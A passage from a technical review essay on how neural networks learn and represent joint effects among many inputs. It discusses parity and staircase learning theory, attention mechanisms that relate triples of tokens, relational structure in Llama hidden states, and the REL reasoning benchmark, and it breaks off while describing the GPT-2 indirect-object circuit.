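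### A random function also gives a U

The curve could also arise from averaging alone. Suppose the masked outputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each four-value calculation then has a standard deviation of 2σ. For a given pair, different contexts use different outputs, so the average over K contexts has a standard deviation of 2σ/√K. K is 1 at both ends of the curve and largest in the middle. With 12 inputs, the strengths at context sizes 0 to 5, relative to size 0, are 1, 0.32, 0.15, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.06, and sizes 6 to 10 mirror sizes 4 to 0.

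Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues make this calculation, but it uses the same cancellation as the proof, applied to the outputs instead of the gradients.

Independent noise doesn't fully reproduce the measured curve for images. Because the researchers averaged only 100 contexts at each size, random outputs would give a strength of 1 at each end and 0.1 at every size from 5% to 95%. Deng and colleagues, however, describe the strength as high at 5% and 95% too.

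A more realistic comparison is a random function that gives similar scores to similar masked images, as even an untrained network tends to do. Two random contexts of 13 patches differ at about 25 patches, while two contexts of 127 differ at about 127. Joint effects in small contexts are therefore more alike and cancel less. The same is true of very large contexts, which differ only in the few patches they leave out. If the correlation between joint effects halves with every 32 patches of difference between their contexts, the strength follows a smooth U even though the function has learned nothing. With 100 sampled contexts, it is about 0.77 at 5% of the patches, 0.27 at half and 0.77 at 95%.

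Wu and colleagues came close to testing this when they measured the curve in networks with random starting parameters. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, untrained ResNets already had much stronger pair effects at small and large context sizes than at medium ones, and training changed the curve little. They attribute the U to the small filters in these networks, which combine only neighbouring pixels, but MLP-Mixer, which mixes information from all patches, also had a similar curve before training. Averaging over contexts would explain the U in both kinds of network.

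The U in image networks is thus mostly present before training, so finding it in so many trained networks is weak evidence about what they have learned. It is harder to say how much of its exact depth comes from averaging, since a trained network's effects may vary more or less from context to context than an untrained network's. Deng and colleagues partly recognise the role of averaging in their 2025 paper, which describes effects in middle-sized contexts as fluctuating strongly with the particular patches in view. If so, networks may use middle-sized contexts heavily, but in ways that differ from one context to the next.

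Departures from the starting curve are more informative, and Wu and colleagues found large ones in graph networks, which treat a molecule as a set of linked atoms. They deleted atoms instead of replacing them with a baseline. Before the networks were trained on QM8, a dataset of small molecules, their pair effects were strongest with few atoms present. After training, one network's pair effects were strongest with 50% to 80% of the atoms present, and another's grew most with 40% to 60% present. Wu and colleagues connect this to functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule many of its chemical properties.

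A peak in the middle also means that the molecular networks must have some effects of order four or more, at least if all the molecules have the same number of atoms. If a function has no effects above order three, each pair effect follows a straight line as the context grows, and the average of the absolute values of straight lines can dip in the middle but cannot peak there. Order four is still within the human limit on the more generous count. The first network's links may also contribute to the peak, because it connects each atom to its eight nearest neighbours and Wu and colleagues rebuilt those links after every deletion. On QM7, another set of molecules, that network's pair effects peaked at nine atoms.

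Researchers could separate weak effects from inconsistent ones in image and language networks by taking the absolute value of the joint effect in each context before averaging, instead of afterwards. If the U disappeared, the networks would be using middle-sized contexts as much as any others. If it remained, and was deeper than in the same networks before training, there would be a bottleneck to explain.

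## Why joint effects of few inputs are learned first

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gradual rise in interaction order during training to falling noise in a network's parameters. Other theories start from the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each parameter would change the error. When an effect needs many inputs at once, a small change to one parameter usually wouldn't noticeably reduce the error unless the network has already picked out some of those inputs for another reason.

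### Parity hides its inputs

Suppose a panel has n switches. Flipping any one of k of them toggles the hall lamp, and the others do nothing. We train a network on random settings of the panel to predict whether the lamp is on. If we write each switch as +1 or −1, the lamp's state depends only on the product of the k relevant switches.

With 30 switches and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible groups, and about 20 examples are usually enough to rule out every wrong one. Searching for the right group is hard because someone who has correctly identified three of the four switches still predicts the lamp no better than chance, so they can't tell a nearly correct guess from any other wrong guess.

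Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) calculated how this affects the gradient in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. In their simplest case, a single neuron adds up all the inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for an input's weight is then a Fourier coefficient of the rule "most inputs are +1". The coefficient has degree k − 1 for a relevant input and k + 1 for an irrelevant one, and coefficients shrink quickly as the degree rises.

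The table applies the formula to 31 switches. The last column gives the number of examples needed for the random error in a relevant switch's gradient to fall to the size of the gradient itself.

| k | Gradient, relevant switch | Gradient, irrelevant switch | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | about 80,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.00006 | about 6.5 million |

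Barak and colleagues also trained a range of networks, including small transformers, with n from 10 to 30 inputs and k from 2 to 4. Every design solved every case with suitable settings, although sometimes in only a fifth of attempts. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Earlier theory implies that no network design can avoid this kind of growth if the gradients contain a fixed amount of noise.

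For most of training, the error stayed close to 50%, then it suddenly dropped, although the weights had been changing slowly throughout. A simplified network that multiplies k sums together shows why this slow change ends abruptly. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. With k = 4, the gradient is 0.001 when the weights are 0.1 and 0.125 when they reach 0.5, so learning speeds up as the weights grow.

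### Staircases

A joint effect is much easier to learn when smaller effects lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 inputs. One was the product of ten inputs. The other was a sum that built up to that product one input at a time:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

The network made no progress on the product alone but learned the sum almost perfectly, including its ten-way term. The Fourier coefficients appeared in order of degree, from lowest to highest.

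A toy neuron with three inputs shows how each term helps with the next. Suppose the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get z, and outputs z + z² + z³. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the main force pushing each weight up early in training is:

- 1 for w₁
- 2w₁ for w₂
- 6w₁w₂ for w₃

Even if all the weights start at zero, w₁ grows immediately, which makes w₂ grow, and together they make w₃ grow. For the target x₁x₂x₃ alone, the force on w₁ is only 6w₂w₃. If every weight starts at 0.01, that force is 0.0006, compared with about 1 for the first target.

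*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) made the condition more precise. The function's Fourier terms must have an ordering in which each term adds at most one input that no earlier term contains. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets this condition, even though it has no two-way or three-way terms. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has no term above order two but fails the condition, because x₃ and x₄ first appear together. The obstacle is the number of new inputs a network must find at once, which can be small even when the order is high.

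The 2022 paper proves that this condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, d. The condition is also sufficient, apart from some special cases such as certain symmetric functions. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks that see each example once, and assumes random, independent inputs, only a fixed number of which affect the output.

In *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), the same three researchers defined a function's "leap" as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs, and they prove a version of this for some functions of normally distributed inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the formula gives about a million steps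 for a leap of one or two and a billion for a leap of three.

Learning a staircase function one term at a time also breaks a joint effect of many inputs into small operations. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes staircase functions as having a "local degree" of two, because each term can be made by combining an earlier term with one more input.

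The ten-item checklist is also a staircase, since its Fourier expansion has a term for every group of its items. These terms are tiny, so the signal is faint, but a network can learn the items one at a time. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result, in which a network approached a single high-order AND effect through low-order ones. If isolated effects are harder to learn, one would also expect the nesting that Butler and colleagues measured in language models.

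### Sensitive functions are fragile in transformers

The average sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits that would each change its output if flipped alone, averaged over all possible settings of the bits. It is n for parity on all n bits, grows in proportion to √n for a majority vote, and is 1 for a rule that copies the first bit. When outputs are +1 or −1, it equals the average Fourier degree, with each degree weighted by the sum of its squared coefficients.

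Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be sensitive to small changes in its parameters. Attention averages over many positions, so in a long input of n bits, a single bit typically changes the result by only about 1/n. For one bit to flip the answer, the network has to magnify this difference. It can do this through layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, but a small random change to the parameters usually destroys the magnification.

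For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 or −1, even a tiny random change to the parameters alters the output on long inputs by an average squared amount of at least about:

average sensitivity / n

For parity on all inputs this is close to 1, about the same error as always answering 0. Such solutions are called sharp minima because the error is low at one point and rises steeply around it. Gradient training tends to find flatter minima.

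Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity got sharper as the inputs got longer, while those for the majority vote and the first bit stayed far flatter. When trained on part of the data for random ten-bit functions, their transformers filled in the rest with less sensitive functions than the real ones. Not all networks have difficulty learning parity, since older recurrent networks, which read one input at a time, learn it easily.

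The theorem barely limits large joint effects within a long text. A parity pattern on ten words out of 1,000 has an average sensitivity of 10, so the formula gives only 0.01. The ten-item checklist has an average sensitivity of about 0.02, lower than that of the rule that copies one input. A transformer could therefore rely on many ten-way AND effects without being fragile in this sense. The theorem also covers only transformers that read the whole input in both directions, which most language models don't do. It describes the solutions rather than the training that leads to them.

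Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, found that raising the degree makes learning harder at lower degrees too. Their upper limit on test error includes a term that grows as the cube of the degree, although the limit assumes an idealised learner that finds flat solutions with small parameters. In small transformers trained on 8,192 examples, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly as the degree rose from one to five. Training took many times longer at degree five than at lower degrees, and it did not converge at any higher degree.

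### Writing out the steps

A language model can work through the hall lamp's switches one at a time, as a person can, by writing down each intermediate result:

t₁ = x₁, then tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ × xᵢ

Each step combines two things, however many switches there are, but the final answer still has an interaction order of n, like the answer about the fifty molecules.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer needs many training steps to learn a k-way parity from the final answers alone. If the training also includes the intermediate parities and supplies the correct earlier results at each stage, the transformer can learn the task in a single update. It can also learn efficiently without being given the earlier results if it has extra data for checking its steps.

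Revealing even one intermediate result can make learning easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain in which most targets are parities of three bits, one of which is the previous target. Revealing the previous target leaves a parity of two bits, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the chain.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with intermediate steps, the solutions stayed flat even on inputs of about 300 bits, ten times as long as in their other parity experiments. Lintilhac and Shaikh's upper limit on the error for parity grows linearly with input length when the intermediate steps are written out, and exponentially when they aren't. A loose upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error is large, but the experiments also suggest that intermediate steps help.

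These benefits depend on the model learning useful steps. For parity, the researchers knew the right steps and could generate as many examples as they liked, but much human writing leaves out the intermediate steps.

### A test on natural language

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers also learn low-order effects first when trained on ordinary text. A distributional simplicity bias is a tendency to learn simple statistics of the training data before more complex ones. Here the order is the number of tokens in a joint effect on the log-probability of a passage, so it includes the token the model has to predict.

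Rende and colleagues made copies, or clones, of a text dataset that were meant to keep only effects up to a chosen order. They first trained simplified transformers in which the attention weights don't depend on the text and each layer's result is squared before the next layer. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs, and squaring again produces products of four. With L layers, the highest order is 2^(L−1) + 1, so two, four and six layers give orders of 3, 9 and 33. (An appendix gives L + 1 instead, but repeated squaring leads to the larger numbers.)

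The simplified models then rewrote 620 passages one token at a time. The passages came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A sentence from the third-order clone begins "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer transformer, similar to BERT, on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone during training.

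| Highest order in the clone | What happened to the loss |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | little change after 10,000 steps |
| 9 | improved until about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |
| no set limit | still improving at 100,000 steps |

For about the first 6,000 steps, the loss was almost the same on every clone, as expected if the transformer was learning only low-order effects. The researchers found a similar sequence on Wikipedia articles. A two-layer GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps but kept improving on the higher-order ones.

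The clones don't separate the orders perfectly. The simplified models used layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the text, so they may have captured some effects above the intended order. A six-layer model also captures low-order effects better than a four-layer one, because it has more parameters. The continued improvement on the last two clones is therefore good evidence that the transformer was still learning subtler patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns involved more than nine tokens.

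An experiment on artificial sequences gives a cleaner result, because the researchers designed the sequences to contain only four-way effects. A simplified three-layer transformer first reached the lowest loss possible from pairwise effects alone and stayed there for a while. It then reached the lowest loss possible with three-way effects, and finally learned the four-way effects.

Other kinds of network learn in a similar order. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

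### Larger models and longer training

The cloned-dataset experiments used transformers with at most four layers. Evidence from larger models covers more training but is a less direct measure of interaction order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from how often short word sequences occur in the training data. As training progressed, the predictions most resembled probabilities based on single words, then on two-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest sequences they tested.

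The larger models moved further from the low-order predictions than the smaller ones did. Early in training, a weighted sum of word frequency, five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. By the end, it explained much less for the largest models, though still at least 50%. Even then, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified, so training had added to their early behavior without fully replacing it.

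Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They found that the loss on an individual token in a particular context usually falls during one short period of training. Tokens that a model can predict from a few preceding ones improve early, while those that need more than 256 tokens of context improve late, as do code and explicit reasoning.

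Context length and interaction order are different quantities, however. A name mentioned 300 tokens earlier can affect the next token through a pairwise effect, and a five-word sequence may contain one five-way effect or several smaller ones. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how quickly GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models improve with more data, using only how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much additional context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The prediction does not separate effects by order.

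Frequency may also explain part of the pattern. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first and that these happen to be low-order. Wang and colleagues did find that models learn rare tokens later. But frequency can't explain the parity results, because the lamp follows its rule in every example, whatever k is. In natural text, the two causes probably reinforce each other, since any particular combination of five words is rarer than the pairs within it.

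Separating the effects of interaction order and frequency would require training on deliberately altered text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely do this at a realistic scale because of the cost. Wang and colleagues changed the mix of training data to favour tokens that a model was ready to learn, which made the loss fall 11% faster. This shows that the data affects the pace of learning, but it does not show whether interaction order or frequency determines the sequence.

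### How far training can climb

A preference for simple patterns can weaken as data accumulates. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare learning to compressing a dataset into a short description, which has to include both the rule and its errors. A simple but unreliable rule gives the shortest description when there is little data, but its errors add up as the data grows, until a complex rule gives a shorter description overall. The networks they tested switched from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this predicts.

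The leap conjecture gives a rough estimate of what a network might learn from trillions of tokens. With 1,000 inputs to search, learning an isolated four-way parity would take about 10¹² steps. A five-way parity would take about 10¹⁵, which is more than the number of tokens in such a training run. With 100 inputs, even a six-way parity would take only about 10¹². These figures ignore constant factors and assume that the inputs are random, which is not true of words in a text. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently because the inputs were not uniformly random.

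The calculation limits the size of each leap a network can make, but not the order it can eventually reach. A ten-way effect may be well within reach of a large model if smaller effects lead up to it. Those smaller effects may later disappear, as most did in Zhou and colleagues' network. Someone examining only the finished network could therefore find a large joint effect without the smaller ones that led to it.

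## How many items attention and hidden states can relate at once

Whether a trained transformer can relate many items in one step depends partly on its architecture. An attention head compares only two tokens at a time. From the hidden state of each token i, it computes three lists of d numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then gives every pair of tokens a score:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

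The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. Token j gets a weight proportional to e^(s(i, j)), and the head passes the weighted average of the values to token i.

### Why pairs are easy and triples are hard

Suppose each token is a number pᵢ, and the network has to decide for each one whether adding another number in the list gives T. If a = pᵢ − T and b = pⱼ, a head can use the score −(a + b)², which is highest when pᵢ + pⱼ = T. This expands to −a² − 2ab − b², which is the dot product of the query (−a², −2a, −1) and the key (1, b, b²). If the head scales the scores up enough, the best match gets nearly all the attention weight, and the MLP only has to check whether that pair sums to T.

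Match3 is the same task for triples. For each number in a list, the network has to decide whether two others bring the total to a multiple of m. If m is 37, the number 10 has a match in any list that also contains 34 and 30, because the three add up to 74, which is twice 37. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky introduced the task in 2023 and showed that one layer of standard attention handles pairs efficiently but not triples. Their proof assumed that the network stores numbers with limited precision. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, proved that one layer still can't handle triples efficiently with infinite precision.

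The proof splits the list in two. A head's output for token i is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of contributions from single tokens, so each part of the list can affect the output only through d + 1 totals per head. But the two missing numbers may be in different parts, and the number of separate facts the network needs about each part grows with the length of the list. A small MLP can't recover all these facts from so few totals, however many digits each total has.

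This is a limit on efficiency, because one layer can still solve Match3 if its size grows with the length of the list. A head could tally which numbers occur, and a large enough MLP could check every combination. The joint effect would then arise in the MLP, which isn't limited to combining two or three items.

Extra layers help when a task can be broken into pairwise steps. For example, finding which country Sam lives in may require combining "Sam lives in Toronto" with "Toronto is in Canada". One small layer can't do this for long lists of people and cities, but two can. The first layer adds "Canada" to the hidden state that records where Sam lives, and the second retrieves it. Other tasks seem harder to split up. Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no apparent way for any fixed number of layers to find every pair of researchers who share a co-author in lists of any length. But their proofs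 cover only single layers, so they don't show what a model with dozens of layers can do.

### Attention built for triples

Third-order attention, also called 2-simplicial attention, scores three tokens together. It uses a second key, k′, and multiplies three numbers at a time:

s(i, j, l) = Σ qᵢ[c] × kⱼ[c] × k′ₗ[c] / √d, over c from 1 to d

One layer of this kind can solve Match3, but a text of n tokens requires n³ scores. Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed as a cheaper alternative, adds up three pairwise comparisons instead:

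s(i, j, l) = (fᵢ · gⱼ + gⱼ · hₗ + hₗ · fᵢ) / √d

Here f, g and h are lists that the head computes from the hidden states. This is enough for Match3 because −(a + b + c)² contains only squares and products of pairs, so the score itself has no three-way effect. Strassen attention picks out triples because the weights are proportional to e^s, which turns a sum into a product. The interaction order therefore depends on whether it is measured on the score or on the weights, just as it depended on the scale in the earlier example of a score that doubled for each input.

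In *Poly-Attention*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) describe all these mechanisms with polynomials. Each variable stands for a token, and each product of variables stands for a comparison between those tokens. The table gives the number of operations for n tokens, ignoring smaller factors, and the time they measured for one layer on 100 tokens.

| Attention | Polynomial | Operations | Time |
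| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | x₁x₂ | n² | 1.1 ms |
| Tree | x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ | n² | 1.4 ms |
| Strassen | x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ | n^2.37 | 3.4 ms |
| Third-order | x₁x₂x₃ | n³ | 13.8 ms |

The operation count for Strassen attention assumes the fastest known method of multiplying matrices, which is impractical. Common methods need about n^2.81 or n³ operations.

Tree attention takes only about n² operations because, for each middle token x₂, the head can first combine all the candidates for x₃ into one result, then use that result when it compares x₁ with x₂. Strassen attention can't do this because x₃ also has to match x₁. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that exact attention takes more than n² operations whenever the comparisons form a loop or involve three or more tokens at once. Tree attention can also follow a longer chain with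 any fixed number of links, such as person to city to country to continent, still in about n² operations. With limited precision, third-order and Strassen attention would need nearly n heads to follow three links.

### What triple attention gains

On artificial tasks, the gains match the theory. Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained single layers on Match3 and three other tasks, and only Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on all four. In Chakrabarti and colleagues' experiments, one layer of tree attention learned to follow two links in fewer training steps than two standard layers, and it ran faster.

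The evidence from language is weaker. Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small transformers on COGS, which tests whether a model can work out the grammar of new combinations of words. Tree attention got 26.5% of the new sentences exactly right and standard attention got 23.9%, but results varied by 9 to 13 percentage points between training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

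At a larger scale, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast and Simplex* that third-order attention improved language models' results in mathematics, coding and reasoning. To limit computation, they let each token consider only 512 nearby candidates for j and 32 for l. With these limits, third-order attention takes about as much computation as standard attention on a text of 48,000 tokens, but about six times as much on one of 8,000. They compared models of similar size trained on the same number of tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than from relating triples.

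Relating larger groups would take far more computation. In *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?*, Dussolle and Liò (2025) extend the third-order formula to any number of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, relating four at once takes a trillion scores per head, and relating five takes a quadrillion. They suggest scoring only groups connected by a path of pairs that already have high scores. That would miss a pattern like the hall lamp's, in which no pair stands out.

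Standard attention compares two tokens at a time, but this doesn't put networks below the human limit of four variables. By the later layers, a token's hidden state may summarise a whole paragraph, so comparing two tokens can relate far more than two items. The MLP can also combine anything in a hidden state. Researchers have to look at what the hidden states contain to find out how many items a model relates.

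### Looking for relations in hidden states

*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) looks for signs of relations with three to six arguments in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each prompt is an artificial text containing several instances of a relation with a fixed number of arguments.

The method derives k coordinates for each token in a prompt from the token's hidden state. For a relation with three arguments, k is 3, so the coordinates of the three argument tokens form a 3 × 3 grid. The determinant of this grid is a single number whose sign shows the tokens' orientation. With two tokens on a plane, the sign shows whether the second lies anticlockwise or clockwise from the first. With three, it distinguishes arrangements that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Swapping any two tokens reverses the sign.

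Kobrosly then measured how consistent the signs were across 20 groups of tokens in each prompt, using entropy:

H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative signs. The entropy is 0 if all the signs are the same and 1 if they are evenly split. For comparison, Kobrosly scrambled the groups by replacing each argument with the one in the same role in another instance. If 19 of 20 true groups have the same sign and the scrambled groups are evenly split, the gap between their entropies is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The table gives the average gaps.

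| Model | 3 arguments | 4 arguments | 5 arguments | 6 arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 70 billion | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 405 billion | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Every gap was positive, and smaller groups of arguments always gave smaller gaps than the full group. Kobrosly takes this as evidence that hidden states have a structure matching the number of arguments. If so, the models represent relations with more arguments than people can handle at once.

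Some of the controls are good. Scrambled groups keep each token's role, so a simple code for "first argument" or "second argument" wouldn't produce a gap. Kobrosly chose the layers in the table after seeing the results, which could have exaggerated the gaps. But when the layer was chosen using half the prompts and the gap was measured on the other half, all 12 gaps remained positive and most hardly changed.

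Word order is a more serious problem. The arguments of a true group come from one passage, in a fixed order, while a scrambled group may take its second argument from an earlier passage than its first. Hidden states also carry information about position. If a token's coordinates were just 1, t and t², where t is its position in the text, the determinant would be positive for any three tokens in text order and negative for three of the other five orders. Position alone could therefore make true groups more consistent than scrambled ones, even if the model represented no relation. Scrambling only in ways that keep the tokens in text order would test this.

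The comparison with smaller groups also favours the full group. A relation with three arguments has three kinds of pair, and Kobrosly's method pools them. If two kinds always had a positive sign and one always had a negative sign, the entropy would be 0.92 and the gap could be at most 0.08, even though each kind was perfectly consistent. The full group avoids this problem because it has only one kind. It is also the largest group tested, so the method can't find a peak at a larger size.

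The gaps remained positive when the prompts used several templates, but the pattern was less regular. The gap for six arguments in the smallest model fell from 0.95 to 0.44, and with four arguments a smaller group had a slightly larger gap than the full one. The largest model was the only one in which the full group always had the largest gap. These results come from one researcher and one family of models, and ordinary text rarely marks the arguments of a relation as clearly as these prompts do.

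### Do the models use this structure?

Kobrosly's patching test used different prompts, each showing an eight-by-eight grid with YES or NO in every cell. In the original version, each row had a YES in its own column. In the altered version, several rows had a YES in the same column. The model had to choose the right description of the grid. Kobrosly ran the altered prompt and replaced the layer 5 hidden states of selected YES and NO tokens with those from the original prompt.

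This moved the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models almost completely to the answer for the original grid. Shifting all the selected hidden states by the same average amount had almost no effect, and neither did adding random noise of the same size. Putting the original hidden states in the wrong order restored only 14% and 9% of the difference. (The smallest model was no better than guessing before any patching.)

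The test shows that these models use the information at the YES and NO tokens. However, layer 5 is early, so replacing a hidden state there may have much the same effect as changing a NO to a YES in the prompt, in which case it is no surprise that the order matters. Each YES also links just one row and one column, so each fact has two arguments. Kobrosly did no patching on the prompts with three to six arguments, so there is no evidence that the models use the orientation found in those prompts.

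Kobrosly also cites a study of how language models track which entity goes with which relation. In that study, hidden states contained a grid-like arrangement of entity–relation pairs, and patching it changed the models' answers. This is more direct evidence that models use such a structure, but it again concerns only pairs.

### Testing behaviour with REL

Another approach is to test whether models make more mistakes when they must relate more items. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* rates tasks by relational complexity, which it defines as the minimum number of independent entities that a solver must relate at once. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced, on algebra, biology and chemistry.

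In the algebra tasks, a model is given a grid of numbers with one missing and chooses from eight answers, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The rule isn't in the prompt. The grids are square, except in tasks where the rule is to sum earlier or neighbouring entries, which use three-dimensional grids.

| Rule | Rated complexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant or steadily changing rows | 1 or 2 | nearly perfect on small grids, up to 91% on 30 × 30 |
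| Sum of four earlier entries | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
| Sum of five earlier entries | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Sum of neighbouring entries | 6 | about 12% |
| Same n numbers in every row, reordered | n | about 12% for Claude and Gemini on 30 × 30 |
| Last entry is the sum of its row, with a plus or minus sign | n | 21% for GPT 5.2 on 9 × 9, chance for the others |

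In the main biology task, the model always receives the DNA sequences of 50 imaginary species and their family tree, and has to list the distantly related species that share a stretch of DNA. As the number of species to list rose from 4 to 25, average accuracy fell from 35% to 1%. The number of species to list explained more of the variation in accuracy than the length of the prompt, the length of the DNA or the distance between species.

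In chemistry, by contrast, accuracy at judging whether a set of molecules shares one formula rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50. The task's complexity on the benchmark is two, however many molecules there are. Together, the two results are good evidence that more entities in a prompt don't necessarily make a problem harder.

### Can the tasks be taken in steps?

The shared-formula task has a low rating because a model can solve it in steps, but a model can solve many of the other tasks that way too. It can add up neighbours by keeping a running total. It can find the missing number in a reordered row by crossing off the numbers one by one. It can find the species that share a stretch of DNA by identifying the stretch and then checking each species in turn. None of these steps requires relating more than a few items.

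Accuracy doesn't always follow the complexity ratings, either. With five-digit numbers, GPT 5.2 solved 91% of the reordering problems on a 9 × 9 grid, which are rated nine, but only 25% of the row-sum problems on a 3 × 3 grid, which are rated three. The models scored at chance on the neighbour task, which is rated six even though the procedure that generates it adds up only four neighbours. They did well on the sum of four earlier entries.

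Finding the rule seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Problems based on sums of earlier entries were easier with larger grids, presumably because these gave more examples of the rule. On the reordering task, Claude often went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and then almost always found the missing number.

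In the biology task, accuracy could drop simply because the list gets longer, since one missing or extra species makes the whole answer wrong. A model that finds each species independently with a probability of 77% would give a full list of four species 35% of the time, but a full list of 25 only about 0.1% of the time, below the 1% the researchers measured. Gemini often found some of the species and left out others, which fits this explanation.

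The researchers argue that the limit is more fundamental, because telling models to work through the biology task in steps helped less as the number of species grew. This instruction raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species and from 15% to 25% with ten species, but did not raise it with 25 species. However, a model that follows the right steps can still make a mistake at any of them. Raising the limit on reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy in algebra by only two or three percentage points, but a much higher token limit might improve it more.

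A chemistry test with a later model, GPT-5.4, is also hard to interpret. With chemistry software, GPT-5.4 found about 9% of the molecules missing from a family, while GPT-5.2 found 10% to 14% without it. But a larger share of the molecules GPT-5.4 listed were correct, so it may just have given shorter lists.

One of the benchmark's additional tasks is closer to the bar-graph experiment, in which experienced adults did no better than chance on five-way interactions. In this task, GPT 5.2 received measurements for every combination of two to six mutations in a protein and chose the best description of how they interact.

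| Mutations | Accuracy across proteins | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 77–83% | 33% |
| 3 | 16–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 7–12% | 25% |

Like the people in that experiment, GPT 5.2 did well with two variables and failed with five. But it did better with four mutations than with three, which a simple capacity limit wouldn't predict, and scores well below chance suggest that it tended to choose a particular wrong answer. The possible descriptions also changed with the number of mutations. Unlike the bar-graph experiment, this task didn't control for the amount of data, and the tables grew from 4 measurements to 64.

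A fairer test of how much a model can relate at once would state the rule, use relations that people can't split into smaller ones, and require an answer without written reasoning. Even then, a model with dozens of layers could take several steps before producing its first word, so researchers would need to examine its components to see how many items it combines in each step.

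## How many circuit components act jointly

Researchers usually report how many of a network's components take part in a behaviour, not how many act jointly. If 26 attention heads each add a fixed amount to the score for the right answer, whatever the other heads do, the circuit has 26 parts but an interaction order of one.

### How large circuits are

One of the most studied circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In a 2023 paper, Kevin Wang and four co-authors traced this ability to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Nine of the heads help detect that "John" appears twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information on and steer later heads away from "John". Three "name movers" then copy "Mary" to the output. Eight backup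 heads can copy the name if the name movers fail, and two "negative name movers" push the output towards the wrong name.

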